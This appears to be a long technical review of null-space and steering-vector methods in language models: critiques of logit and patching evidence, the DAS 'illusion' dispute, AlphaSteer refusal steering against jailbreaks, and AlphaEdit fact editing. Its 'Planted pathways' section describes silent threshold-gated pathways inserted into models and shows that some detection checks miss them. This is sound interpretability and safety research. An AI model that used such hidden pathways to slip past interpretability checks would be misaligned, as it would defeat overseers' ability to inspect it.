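| Qwen | 1/2 | 127 | 0.873 | 0.938 |
| Qwen | 3/4 | 116 | 0.884 | 0.943 |

All six printed values equal 1 − rank/1000, so someone probably divided by 1,000 instead of d. The appendix puts the ratio of null to non-null dimensions in Llama at 70.9, which matches 0.986, not 0.943. Correcting the error makes the fractions larger, so it doesn't weaken the paper's case. But a larger share of directions without variation still isn't evidence that later layers ignore them.

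### What the logit table shows

The appendix includes a more direct test. For each model and trait, it reports three distances between vectors of next-token logits:

- from the unsteered model to the model steered with v
- from the model steered with v to the model steered with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is as long as v
- from the model steered with v to the model steered with a random vector of the same length instead

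If v⊥ were in the null space, adding it would barely move the logits. In Qwen, adding v⊥ for formality moves them by 40.9, compared with 43.7 for steering. For truthfulness, adding v⊥ moves them further than steering does, by 118.2 compared with 113.1.

Venkatesh and Kurapath focus instead on R, the ratio of the second distance to the third. It ranges from 0.47 to 0.73, and they take values below 1 as evidence that perpendicular additions disturb the model less than random vectors do. However, the two comparisons involve steps of different lengths. The calculations below use the paper's numbers but do not appear in it.

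Let v have length L. Going from v to v + v⊥ is a step of length L. Going from v to a random vector w is the step w − v. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to v, so this step has length

√(L² + L²) = √2 L

If the network responds equally to every direction and in proportion to the length of the step, then

R = L / (√2 L) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

A network with no null space would thus produce a ratio of 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen are 0.71, 0.73, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.67.

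The ratios for Llama are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68. They have a simple explanation too, which is that the model responds more strongly to v than to a random vector. Let b be the distance that v moves the logits, and r the distance that a random vector of the same length moves them. If the two changes are roughly perpendicular, replacing v by w moves the logits by √(r² + b²), which gives

R = r / √(r² + b²)

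The table uses the first distance as b and the second as r.

| Model and trait | Adding v | Adding v⊥ to v | Replacing v by a random vector | R in the paper | R from geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 86.2 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 73.1 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
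| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 96.9 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama, sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 100.9 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The prediction is within about 0.05 of the reported ratio in nine of the ten cases, and no null space is needed to explain any of them. This is expected, because v⊥ is a random vector with its small component along v removed. In Llama, that component is typically 1.6% of the vector's length, so v⊥ and w are practically the same kind of vector.

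We can also test the paper's estimate against the table. Because v is a difference of means, it is built from differences between states and should lie mostly in the directions along which the states vary. If the later layers of Llama responded equally to the 59 directions with variation at the steered layer and to nothing else, a random vector would move the logits about √(59/4,096), or 12%, as far as v does. In the table, random vectors move them 54% to 84% as far. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 25%, and the table shows 85% to 105%. The later layers evidently respond to much more than the directions along which the 200 states varied.

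The table also has a weakness, because logit distances include shifts that softmax cancels. Llama's 64.4 for formality could in principle be a uniform rise of 0.18 in every logit. KL divergences would show how much of the response affects the probabilities. But the distances for v have the same weakness, and it doesn't make the table evidence for a null space.

### Why the trait scores hardly changed

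If v⊥ moves the logits almost as far as v, the similar trait scores need another explanation. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest one in the appendix, comparing the effect of v to a steady wind and that of v⊥ to turbulence, which may carry comparable energy but doesn't push the text consistently toward a trait. This is plausible, but it implies that the later layers read v⊥ and change the output in a way the trait score doesn't capture.

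A trait score is a very narrow reader because it returns a single number. For each prompt, the gradient of the expected score with respect to the added vector is one vector with 4,096 coordinates in Llama, so a small change to the steering vector affects the score only through its component along that gradient. With 50 test prompts there are at most 50 gradients, so at least 4,046 dimensions have no first-order effect on any of the scores. A random v⊥ has on average 99% of its squared length in those dimensions, and this would be true even if the later layers responded strongly to every direction in the stream.

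Averaging hides some of the rest, because d compares only the average scores, in which rises on some prompts cancel falls on others.

The length of v⊥ matters as well. The trait tests add a vector of length 1, but the logit test adds one as long as v. If v had a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so similar scores would not be surprising.

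The scores also weren't always similar. For truthfulness and agreeableness, d reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to extract the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers for these traits. That explanation is doubtful because the spread of the scores is in the denominator of d, so extra noise should normally make d smaller.

### What survives

A weaker version of the central conclusion still holds. Successfully steering a trait does not identify a unique direction, because trait scores on a limited set of prompts place far fewer constraints on a vector than it has dimensions. With 50 prompts and small changes, this follows from counting constraints and dimensions, without assuming shared null spaces. Venkatesh and Kurapath are therefore right that behavioral tests alone don't justify saying that a steering vector represents a concept.

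Two vectors can produce equally formal texts and still differ in how they affect the answer's facts, length or language, so we can't conclude from their equal success that the difference between them is unused.

Venkatesh and Kurapath did not verify that the space estimated from activations coincides with the null space of the Jacobian, which they acknowledge and which is the main gap, although they consider the behavioral results supportive. They tested only two models, at middle layers, and note that the effect size may differ elsewhere. They leave the exact nonlinear case to future work.

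An earlier version of the argument lists conditions that could make a steering vector unique, such as sparsity or consistency across layers, but the experiments don't test whether they do. A more immediate next step would be to measure E[JᵀJ] at the steered layers. If some of its eigenvalues stayed near zero on new prompts, the corresponding eigenvectors would be candidates for the directions the paper describes. Adding them at the full length of v would then show whether the predictions change.

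## Testing the claim by intervention

Weights and derivatives can suggest that part of a concept vector is unused, but confirming this requires running the edited model. Adding the unused part by itself in one context isn't enough, because it may matter only alongside the rest of the vector or only in some contexts.

### The protocol

Once the claim template is filled in, the test has seven steps:

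1. Split v into v_read and v_null for the named reader.
2. On every input, run the model with nothing added, with v, with v_read alone and with v_null alone.
3. Compute the interaction, which is the effect of v minus the effects of its two parts.
4. Remove the component along v_null from states where it occurs naturally.
5. Repeat the runs that showed an effect with the attention weights frozen, to locate the route.
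6. Vary the contexts and the token positions.
7. Record logits as well as behavior throughout.

The reader in step 1 is usually the head or layer whose null space someone has calculated. The output comes from the reader in the claim, which is often all the computation from that layer to the next-token prediction. Each part should have the length it has within the steering vector, at every strength the claim covers. The step-size sweep supplies these strengths, and the frozen-scale check shows whether an effect comes only from the change in the state's length.

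### The interaction term

Let f(h) be the output measure at state h. The interaction is

I = [f(h + v) − f(h)] − [f(h + v_read) − f(h)] − [f(h + v_null) − f(h)]

Suppose that v is a sentiment vector, and f is the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "terrible". The numbers are invented.

| Added to the state | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | – |
| v_read | 1.8 | 0.8 |
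| v_null | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| v | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The interaction is 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.1. On its own, v_null has almost no effect. But if v_read is already in the state, adding v_null raises the logit difference from 1.8 to 3.0, so dropping v_null from the steering vector would remove 60% of the effect. The gated neuron from the discussion of nonlinear steps behaves the same way, with an interaction of 1.76 when both its dot products start at zero.

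If f is linear, the interaction is always zero. A softmax or sigmoid at the end can create a nonzero interaction even when the parts' effects on the logits add. If each part raises a logit difference from 0 to 2, and both together raise it to 4, the interaction in the logits is zero. The probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with either part and to 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28. The interaction is therefore best computed from logit differences, and separately for each input so that interactions of opposite sign don't cancel.

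### Removing the part where it occurs naturally

Adding v_null shows whether a reader would respond to it, and removing it shows whether the model relies on it in ordinary text. Let n be v_null scaled to length 1, and let m be the average of n·h over the inputs. The edited state is

h′ = h − (n·h − m)n

This sets the component along n to its average, which disturbs the state less than setting it to zero.

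If the removal changes the output, the part is in use on those inputs. If the output doesn't change, the next step is to check how much n·h varied. If it hardly varied, the removal hardly moved the state, so the direction could still be dormant. Later components may also compensate for the loss, as in self-repair, or the model may keep the same information along another direction.

### Locating the route

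We freeze attention by recording every head's attention weights in the unedited run, then adding v_null again and forcing the heads to use the recorded weights. The part of the effect that this removes depended on changed attention weights, and the rest travels through the values, the MLPs or the direct path to the unembedding. We can locate the route more precisely by freezing one layer, head or position at a time.

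Freezing the attention weights is useful when a head's value matrix does not read v_null but the output changes anyway. If freezing them removes the change, the likely readers are query or key matrices in the same layer or a later one.

### How many contexts are enough

Suppose that v_null has an effect above the tolerance in a fraction p of contexts. The chance of seeing no effect in n independent contexts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

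p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the effect stays within the tolerance in all n sampled contexts, then with 95% confidence it exceeds the tolerance in at most about 3/n of contexts, which is 1% for 300 contexts. A single context above the tolerance raises this bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%, and refutes any claim that the effect stays within the tolerance for every input in the set.

The bound requires independent contexts drawn from the set the claim covers. Three hundred prompts made from ten templates may not qualify. If the effect depends on the template, there are effectively only ten contexts, and the bound is 26%.

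The test should also intervene at each position the claim names, and at all of them at once if the claim allows that.

### How a patch can mislead

Many researchers test directions by patching instead of adding a fixed vector. They run the model on a source input and a base input, then replace part of the base state with the corresponding part of the source state. For a direction d of length 1, the patched state is

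h_base + [d·(h_source − h_base)] d

The researcher chooses only the direction, and the two inputs determine the length of the step. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a toy network to show that this can make a direction look used for the wrong reason. The network turns a number x into the state x(1, 0, 1) and returns the dot product of that state with (0, 2, 1), so its output is x.

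The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant because it is always zero, and the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we patch from x = 5 into x = 1.

| Patched part | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
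| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the full effect without changing the third coordinate. The difference in the first coordinate determines how far the patch moves the activation. The patch adds half of that difference to the second coordinate, which has an output weight of 2. No input would give the second coordinate itself a value of 2.

Because this network is linear, adding fixed vectors would produce no interaction between the disconnected and dormant parts. Patching produces one because the disconnected part determines how far the dormant part moves. A successful patch along a concept vector is therefore no evidence that the network reads every part of the vector.

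### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task that Merullo and colleagues used, where the right answer is the name that isn't repeated. The layer 8 MLP lies between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the heads that use this signal, but it seems to contribute little to the task.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in this MLP's 3,072 neuron activations. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching in the source input's activation makes the model give the source input's answer. The MLP's activations reach the rest of the network only through its output matrix, which has 768 rows, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect anything later in the network, unlike null directions in the residual stream.

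For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. They found no direction there that all later query matrices ignore, so they split the trained direction using only the query matrices of three heads known to copy the name. In the table, 100% means that the model's average preference for the correct name has disappeared, and higher values mean it has reversed.

| Patched part | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers switched | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers switched |
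|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole state | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the read part accounts for nearly all of the effect. In the MLP, the null part alone removes 0% of the preference and the read part alone removes 13.5%, but the full direction removes 46.7%. The null part also separates the two name orders much more clearly than the read part does, which is consistent with the toy network. When the researchers gave the MLP random weights, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. So the direction seems to exist because of the MLP's position in the network, regardless of what the MLP has learned.

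Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that a network's states naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a direction that faithfully follows this variation will usually have a null part as well.

They demonstrate this with (0, 0, 1), the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. Its read part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. By this test, the genuine direction would count as an illusion. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gets 40% by the same calculation, which is higher than the genuine one.

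These percentages depend on leaving the read parts shorter than length 1. If we stretch them to length 1, both become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and both have the full effect. Stretching therefore closes the gap for (0, 0, 1), contrary to a footnote in the reply that says it would widen the gap. With or without stretching, the test can't identify the genuine direction in the toy network. It is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose output matrix has 768 rows instead of one.

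Wu and colleagues also see the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find any structure, since other applications of DAS reach around 85%. They point out that the share of preference removed can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. In response to this kind of objection, Makelov and colleagues argue in their paper that several heads write the name signal, so one component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely switches the answer alone.

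Both arguments are sound, so a test should report logits and behavior together. The reply's point about a further experiment on factual recall is also correct. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that always returns the source answer would pass.

The two groups partly agree. In Wu and colleagues' own run, intervening on the MLP switched 4% of answers, and intervening on the residual stream switched 70%. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of the effect as a discovery about latent structure in the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, though they think this is unlikely.

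I think the −8% result for the whole MLP state is the strongest evidence that GPT-2 doesn't use the MLP direction, because this result doesn't depend on how anyone splits the direction. When the MLP's activations change as they would with the other name order, the model doesn't move toward the other name. The learned direction, however, shows that the rest of the network can respond to an unusual MLP state.

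### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

The trained direction in GPT-2's residual stream removed more of the preference than the whole state did, although the whole state contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this is possible. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To first order, patching along d has the effect

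e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

and whole-state patching has the effect w·Δ. If we divide the state into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to that of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching because it moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input doesn't change.

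For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

In the toy network, this is 8.3 for the change from 1 to 5, compared with 4 for the whole state. If w and Δ are perpendicular, intervening on the whole state has no effect, but intervening along the halfway direction still does, which is the same disconnected-plus-dormant combination as before.

### How much the training objective explains

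A larger effect might still mean that DAS had isolated the concept more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the training objective. They used 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and measured effects at the last state before the unembedding. Replacing that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this effect T.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability of the source answer. With this objective, the learned direction produced an effect larger than T in 1,096 of the 1,124 model-task combinations where some direction clearly could. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across models. Training from the same random starting directions with an objective that penalized any deviation from T typically produced an effect 3% away from T. The objective therefore accounts for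 most of the excess at this location.

The excess does not always show up in accuracy. In 317 cases where the cross-entropy direction exceeded T, both that direction and whole-state patching produced the right answer on every test pair.

They compared the two kinds of patch inside six smaller models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them (90%), typically by 0.14 T. A direction trained to match the whole-state effect at its own location came close to that effect, but one trained to reach T exceeded it at most locations, because a single location usually produces only part of T.

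At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although patching the whole state showed no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T. Freezing the attention weights removed 75% of the total DAS effect at these locations.

The formula for e(d) also explains how attention can produce such effects, with w replaced by the gradient of a head's attention score. If the score doesn't depend on the natural difference Δ, patching the whole state leaves it unchanged, but patching along a direction partway between Δ and this gradient can still raise it. An effect at such a location is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the location for the concept, though it does show that some states there would change the output.

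Concept vectors are often differences of means, which are less prone to the problem. Outside the name task, differences of means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, the average gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times.

Whole-state patching is a good reference for an effect's size, but it can't identify a faithful direction alone. In the toy network, patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than whole-state patching. Whole-state patching can also miss an effect that needs several tokens at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz could have missed such effects because they patched only the last token of each region and added at most one other region. They tested patches in models without instruction training,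 so their percentages don't carry over to steering.

### Planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions work through the mechanism the model normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with a known answer by planting silent pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit has a threshold above the highest value it receives on any benchmark prompt, so it stays off on those prompts unless an intervention pushes its input past the threshold. Disabling the pathways then shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

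The experiments included 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. One task was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

Researchers often check whether a patched state lies unusually far from natural ones. Liu and Chen measured how often such checks rated a success through a planted pathway as farther from natural states than a genuine success, where 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest natural state and a related local measure scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, below chance, and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Successes through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change to the state is enough when the pathway helps.

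Two other measures at the edited location, including one proposed by Grant and colleagues, gave inconsistent results. A small distance from natural states is therefore no evidence that an edit works by the natural route.

Their own test records the range of each later MLP neuron's activation on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. The test's design partly guarantees this result, because holding neurons within their range removes exactly this out-of-range activity.

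A harder version spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination was unusual. The test then scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving each layer's activity toward similar natural examples before the test raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but the score was still 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task and 0.57 on GPT-2's. This kind of pathway therefore remains hard to detect.

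DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes relied on them. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions of variation and from the direction it had found in the original model, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases, mostly through planted pathways. Searching the supposedly unused part of a state for a direction that works may therefore turn up one that the model never uses on ordinary text.

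### How often this happens in unmodified models

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. Restricted DAS gave similar results. When it excluded only the strongest direction of variation and the original DAS direction in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes showed this dependence. The 3/n rule would put the rate below about 0.13%, but the true bound is looser because these successes share templates and nouns and so aren't independent.

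The results differed in Qwen2.5-7B. Standard interventions again produced almost no such cases, but with restricted DAS they made up 49 of 154 successes (32%) on the verb task, 10 of 71 on the pronoun task, and none of 206 on the name task. All the cases occurred at the last token, before the later layers. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the natural mechanism for certain, and later layers may react to the test itself.

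The low numbers for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out wrong-route successes in which individual neurons stay within their range. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% when neurons left their range. The criterion also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that attention carries most of the effect at locations where whole-state patching shows none, so a thorough test should freeze attention as well as restrict neurons.

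### What each outcome permits one to say

Each wording still needs the details from the claim template. In the table, "the part" means v_null, except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The weights map the part to zero, and nobody has run the model | "This matrix ignores the part." |
| The part alone has no effect, and the interaction is also within tolerance, in all n independent contexts | "We found no effect on this output at these positions and step sizes. With 95% confidence, an effect occurs in at most about 3/n of such contexts." |
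| The part alone has no effect, but the interaction is clear | "The later layers respond to the part in combination with the rest of the vector." |
| The part has an effect that disappears when the normalization scale is frozen | "The part acts by changing the length of the state." |
| The part has an effect that disappears when attention is frozen | "This head ignores the part, but it changes the output through attention weights." |
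| Removing the part from natural states changes the output | "The model uses the part on these inputs." |
| Adding the part has an effect, but natural states hardly vary along it | "The direction is dormant on these inputs." |
| Natural states vary along the part, but neither adding nor removing it has an effect | "We found no sign that this reader uses the part on these inputs. It appears to be disconnected." |
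| The logits change, but the behavior doesn't | "The part affects the predictions, but not enough to change this behavior." |
| A patch along a learned direction has more effect than whole-state patching | "This direction can change the output by more than the natural change at this location does." |
| A patch along a learned direction has an effect, but whole-state patching has none | "An edit here can change the output. We have no evidence that the model uses this location for the concept on these inputs." |

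## Building edits that a chosen reader ignores

Testing can show that a reader ignores a given vector. Several other methods first choose a reader or a set of inputs, then build an edit designed to leave it undisturbed. They provide the best evidence that one can find or train a nearly fixed null space, because their results get visibly worse where this constraint fails.

### Hiding a change from the first matrix

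If the whole input has to pass through one matrix, as in the vision transformers discussed earlier, every later reader is guaranteed to ignore edits in that matrix's null space. This holds for every image and every step size. Liu and colleagues used this null space to print a conference logo across photographs. The predicted classes all stayed the same, and the model's confidence changed by about 0.0001.

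The matrix must have a null space if a patch contains more numbers than the matrix returns. Otherwise, whether it has one depends on the weights. In a base-sized model whose matrix returns 768 numbers, the null space has 2,304 dimensions for patches of 32 × 32 pixels, 2 dimensions for 16 × 16 and none for 8 × 8.

For the nonlinear layers, Liu and colleagues trained the model to be less affected by vectors that already had little effect on its predictions. In each of 20 rounds, they searched for a vector whose average effect on the predictions was below 0.03, then trained the model for 40 steps on images with and without that vector. The vectors that met this limit grew longer over the rounds, which informally suggests that the approximate null space was growing. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose, from 74.2% to 77.5% in a small model.

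The remaining effect was 0.025 to 0.029, which by the formula in the training algorithm is an average squared distance between two lists of class probabilities. Moving 12 percentage points from one class to another on every image would give about 0.029, so the effect is larger than it may seem. The tolerance also applies only on average across images, and only to the vectors that the search found.

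### Replacing a block by a matrix

Large vision transformers give a few patches states with extremely large norms, and a small model trained to imitate a large one then concentrates on those patches. *SiNGER* reduces these norms through changes that should not affect the large model's next block. It looks for these changes in the effective null space of the matrix that approximates the block's MLP.

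The paper checked this stand-in against the real block. Moving the input along the matrix's null directions changed the block's output by a distance of 0.169, and the cosine similarity between the old and new outputs was 0.979. Null directions from the block's full Jacobian did slightly worse, at 0.191 and 0.956. The crude matrix therefore seems no worse than the Jacobian. But the comparison doesn't include random directions, so it doesn't show that the block responds unusually weakly to either set.

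*SiNGER*'s stated goal of an unchanged block output is also the wrong one, because the residual stream carries an edit past the block at full length even when the block ignores it. In the trained system, the average cosine similarity between original and edited states was 0.957 before the next block and 0.973 after it, or roughly 17 and 13 degrees. Most of the change therefore survived the block, even though training also penalized differences after it. The null space is a useful starting point for training, but it does not guarantee that the block will ignore the final edit. Starting from null directions instead of random ones brought no measurable gain in performance.

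### Steering that vanishes on benign prompts

Adding a refusal vector to every state makes a model refuse harmful requests, but also many harmless ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the state h:

h′ = h + λΔPh

Here λ sets the strength, P is a projection matrix and Δ is a learned matrix. To get P, they record the last-token states of about 14,000 benign prompts and make them the columns of a matrix H. They then find the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, collect those with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U, and set

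P = UUᵀ

If these eigenvalues are zero, PH = 0, and the steering vector ΔPh is zero for every sampled state. Finally, linear regression fits Δ so that ΔPh approximates the refusal vector on 2,000 harmful prompts.

Suppose all sampled benign states have a third coordinate of 0. P then keeps only the third coordinate. Δ can produce the refusal vector (3, 0, 0) from a harmful state (1, 1, 2) by multiplying the third coordinate by 1.5 and writing the result to the first. The benign state (2, 1, 0) gets a steering vector of zero at any strength. But a new benign state (1, 2, 0.4) gets (0.6, 0, 0), a fifth of the refusal vector.

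The reader with the null space is the added matrix ΔP, not a part of the model. P can therefore use directions in which benign states have almost no component, although this wouldn't show what the model's own layers ignore. The edit doesn't change a benign state in the span of the sample, so every later reader gets the same input at any edit strength. This guarantee doesn't cover states outside that span.

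In practice, Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, which leaves 1,638 protected directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. These directions contained 95.9% to 99.3% of the squared length of benign test states, depending on the layer. The steering matrix can respond to the remainder, which corresponds to 8% to 20% of a state's length.

The effect on benign performance was still small. The table shows the average score on four tests, which cover instruction following, mathematics and willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

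| Model | Unsteered | Fixed refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

With AlphaSteer, the models also refused between 92% and 98% of jailbreak attempts, up from between 21% and 48%. The refusal rate on harmful prompts can depend heavily on the steering strength λ. Llama refused 2% of one type of attack at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5.

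How well AlphaSteer protects benign prompts depends on the sample of benign prompts it uses. Leaving out all mathematics prompts hardly affected the mathematics scores, because the other prompts still covered 92% of the squared length of the mathematics prompts' states. Using only 3,000 benign prompts lowered Llama's average score from 67.3 to 52.9. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested AlphaSteer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that Sheng and colleagues didn't use as a source of benign prompts. AlphaSteer lost more accuracy than the rival method, most clearly on Qwen2.5-7B.

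### Protecting stored facts from a weight edit

AlphaSteer borrowed its projection from a method that changes weights instead of states. An MLP's output matrix W multiplies a vector k of neuron activations, called a key, and writes the result to the residual stream. One can change a stored fact by changing what W returns for that fact's key. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this with an update of the form ΔP, where P projects onto the null space of the keys to preserve. For each preserved key,

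(W + ΔP)k = Wk

The keys come from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. As in AlphaSteer, the equation holds for all later readers, but only for keys in the span of the sample.

The protection is also only approximate, because Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. The squared changes over all preserved keys can therefore total as much as 0.01 times the squared size of the update. If the total update grows tenfold, this sum could grow 100-fold, so the protection may weaken as edits accumulate.

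After 2,000 edits, Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% when the edits were made with MEMIT, an earlier method without the projection. On questions about related facts, the share of correct preferences fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, and to 51.6% with MEMIT. Related facts probably have keys similar to those of the edited facts, so they are a difficult test for a constraint based on a general sample.

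Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these preference scores and extended the test to 10,000 edits. The model's general abilities stayed largely stable up to about 3,000 edits. The next table shows both preference scores at higher edit counts.

| Model | New answer preferred after 2,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 edits | Related facts correct before editing | Related facts correct after 2,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 edits |
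|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99% / 49% / 69% | 89% | 69% / 49% / 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% / 48% / 48% | 87% | 66% / 47% / 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% / 49% / 48% | 78% | 66% / 51% / 52% |
| GPT-J | 100% / 48% / 98% | 83% | 76% / 51% / 62% |

Each score compares two answers, so guessing would give 50%. All four models were at that level after 5,000 edits. GPT-J's return to 98% is hard to reconcile with accumulating damage, and its scores on general language tasks had declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real, so the exact breaking point is uncertain. Llama-3-8B's decline is clearer, since its score on a yes/no reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits, dropping sharply after about 5,000.

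Problems can also appear earlier. After 2,000 edits, the models wrote incoherent text, although their preference scores looked fine. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or the published code caused the incoherence.

In Gemma-2-2B, only 45% of the edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is the normalization this model applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. That could explain why edits fail to produce the new facts, but it can't explain damage to the preserved ones, because if W returns the same vector as before, the normalized vector is also the same.

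### Steering attention without diverting it

*Don't Lose Focus* studies steering vectors that researchers add to a head's queries. Adding r to a query changes the score of token j by r·k_j, up to a constant factor. Softmax cancels any part of this change that all tokens share, just as it cancels the effect of adding the same vector to every key. The attention weights therefore stay the same only if r has the same dot product with every key. But a query affects the output only through the attention weights, so a vector that meets this condition does no steering.

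Even an approximate version of the condition was too strict. In the paper, removing only the directions that account for 20% of the variance in the keys made steering toward truthful answers largely ineffective.

The paper's solution, steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP), protects less. For each head, it finds the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention on ordinary tasks. It calculates how the keys of these focus tokens differ from those of the remaining tail tokens. It then removes from the steering vector the directions that account for 90% of these differences, measured by their squared length. It does this only in the 20% of heads where steering would divert attention most.

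Suppose the query is (1, 0), the focus tokens have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the tail tokens have keys (0, 1) and (0, −1). The focus and tail keys differ mainly in the first coordinate.

| Added to the query | Attention to the two focus tokens | Attention to the two tail tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48%, 48% | 2%, 2% |
| (−2, 1) | 4%, 1% | 84%, 11% |
| (0, 1) | 84%, 11% | 4%, 1% |

The full vector (−2, 1) moves nearly all attention to the tail. Setting its first coordinate to zero still changes which of the two focus tokens gets more attention, but their combined share stays at 95%. Only the zero vector would leave all four attention weights unchanged.

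In Llama-3.1-8B, SKOP kept at least 94% of the gain from ordinary query steering on each of four behaviors. The unsteered model averaged 59.6 on four tests of general ability. Ordinary query steering lowered the average to 26.6, while SKOP lowered it to 55.5, a relative loss of 7%. SKOP's loss was larger on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.6%.

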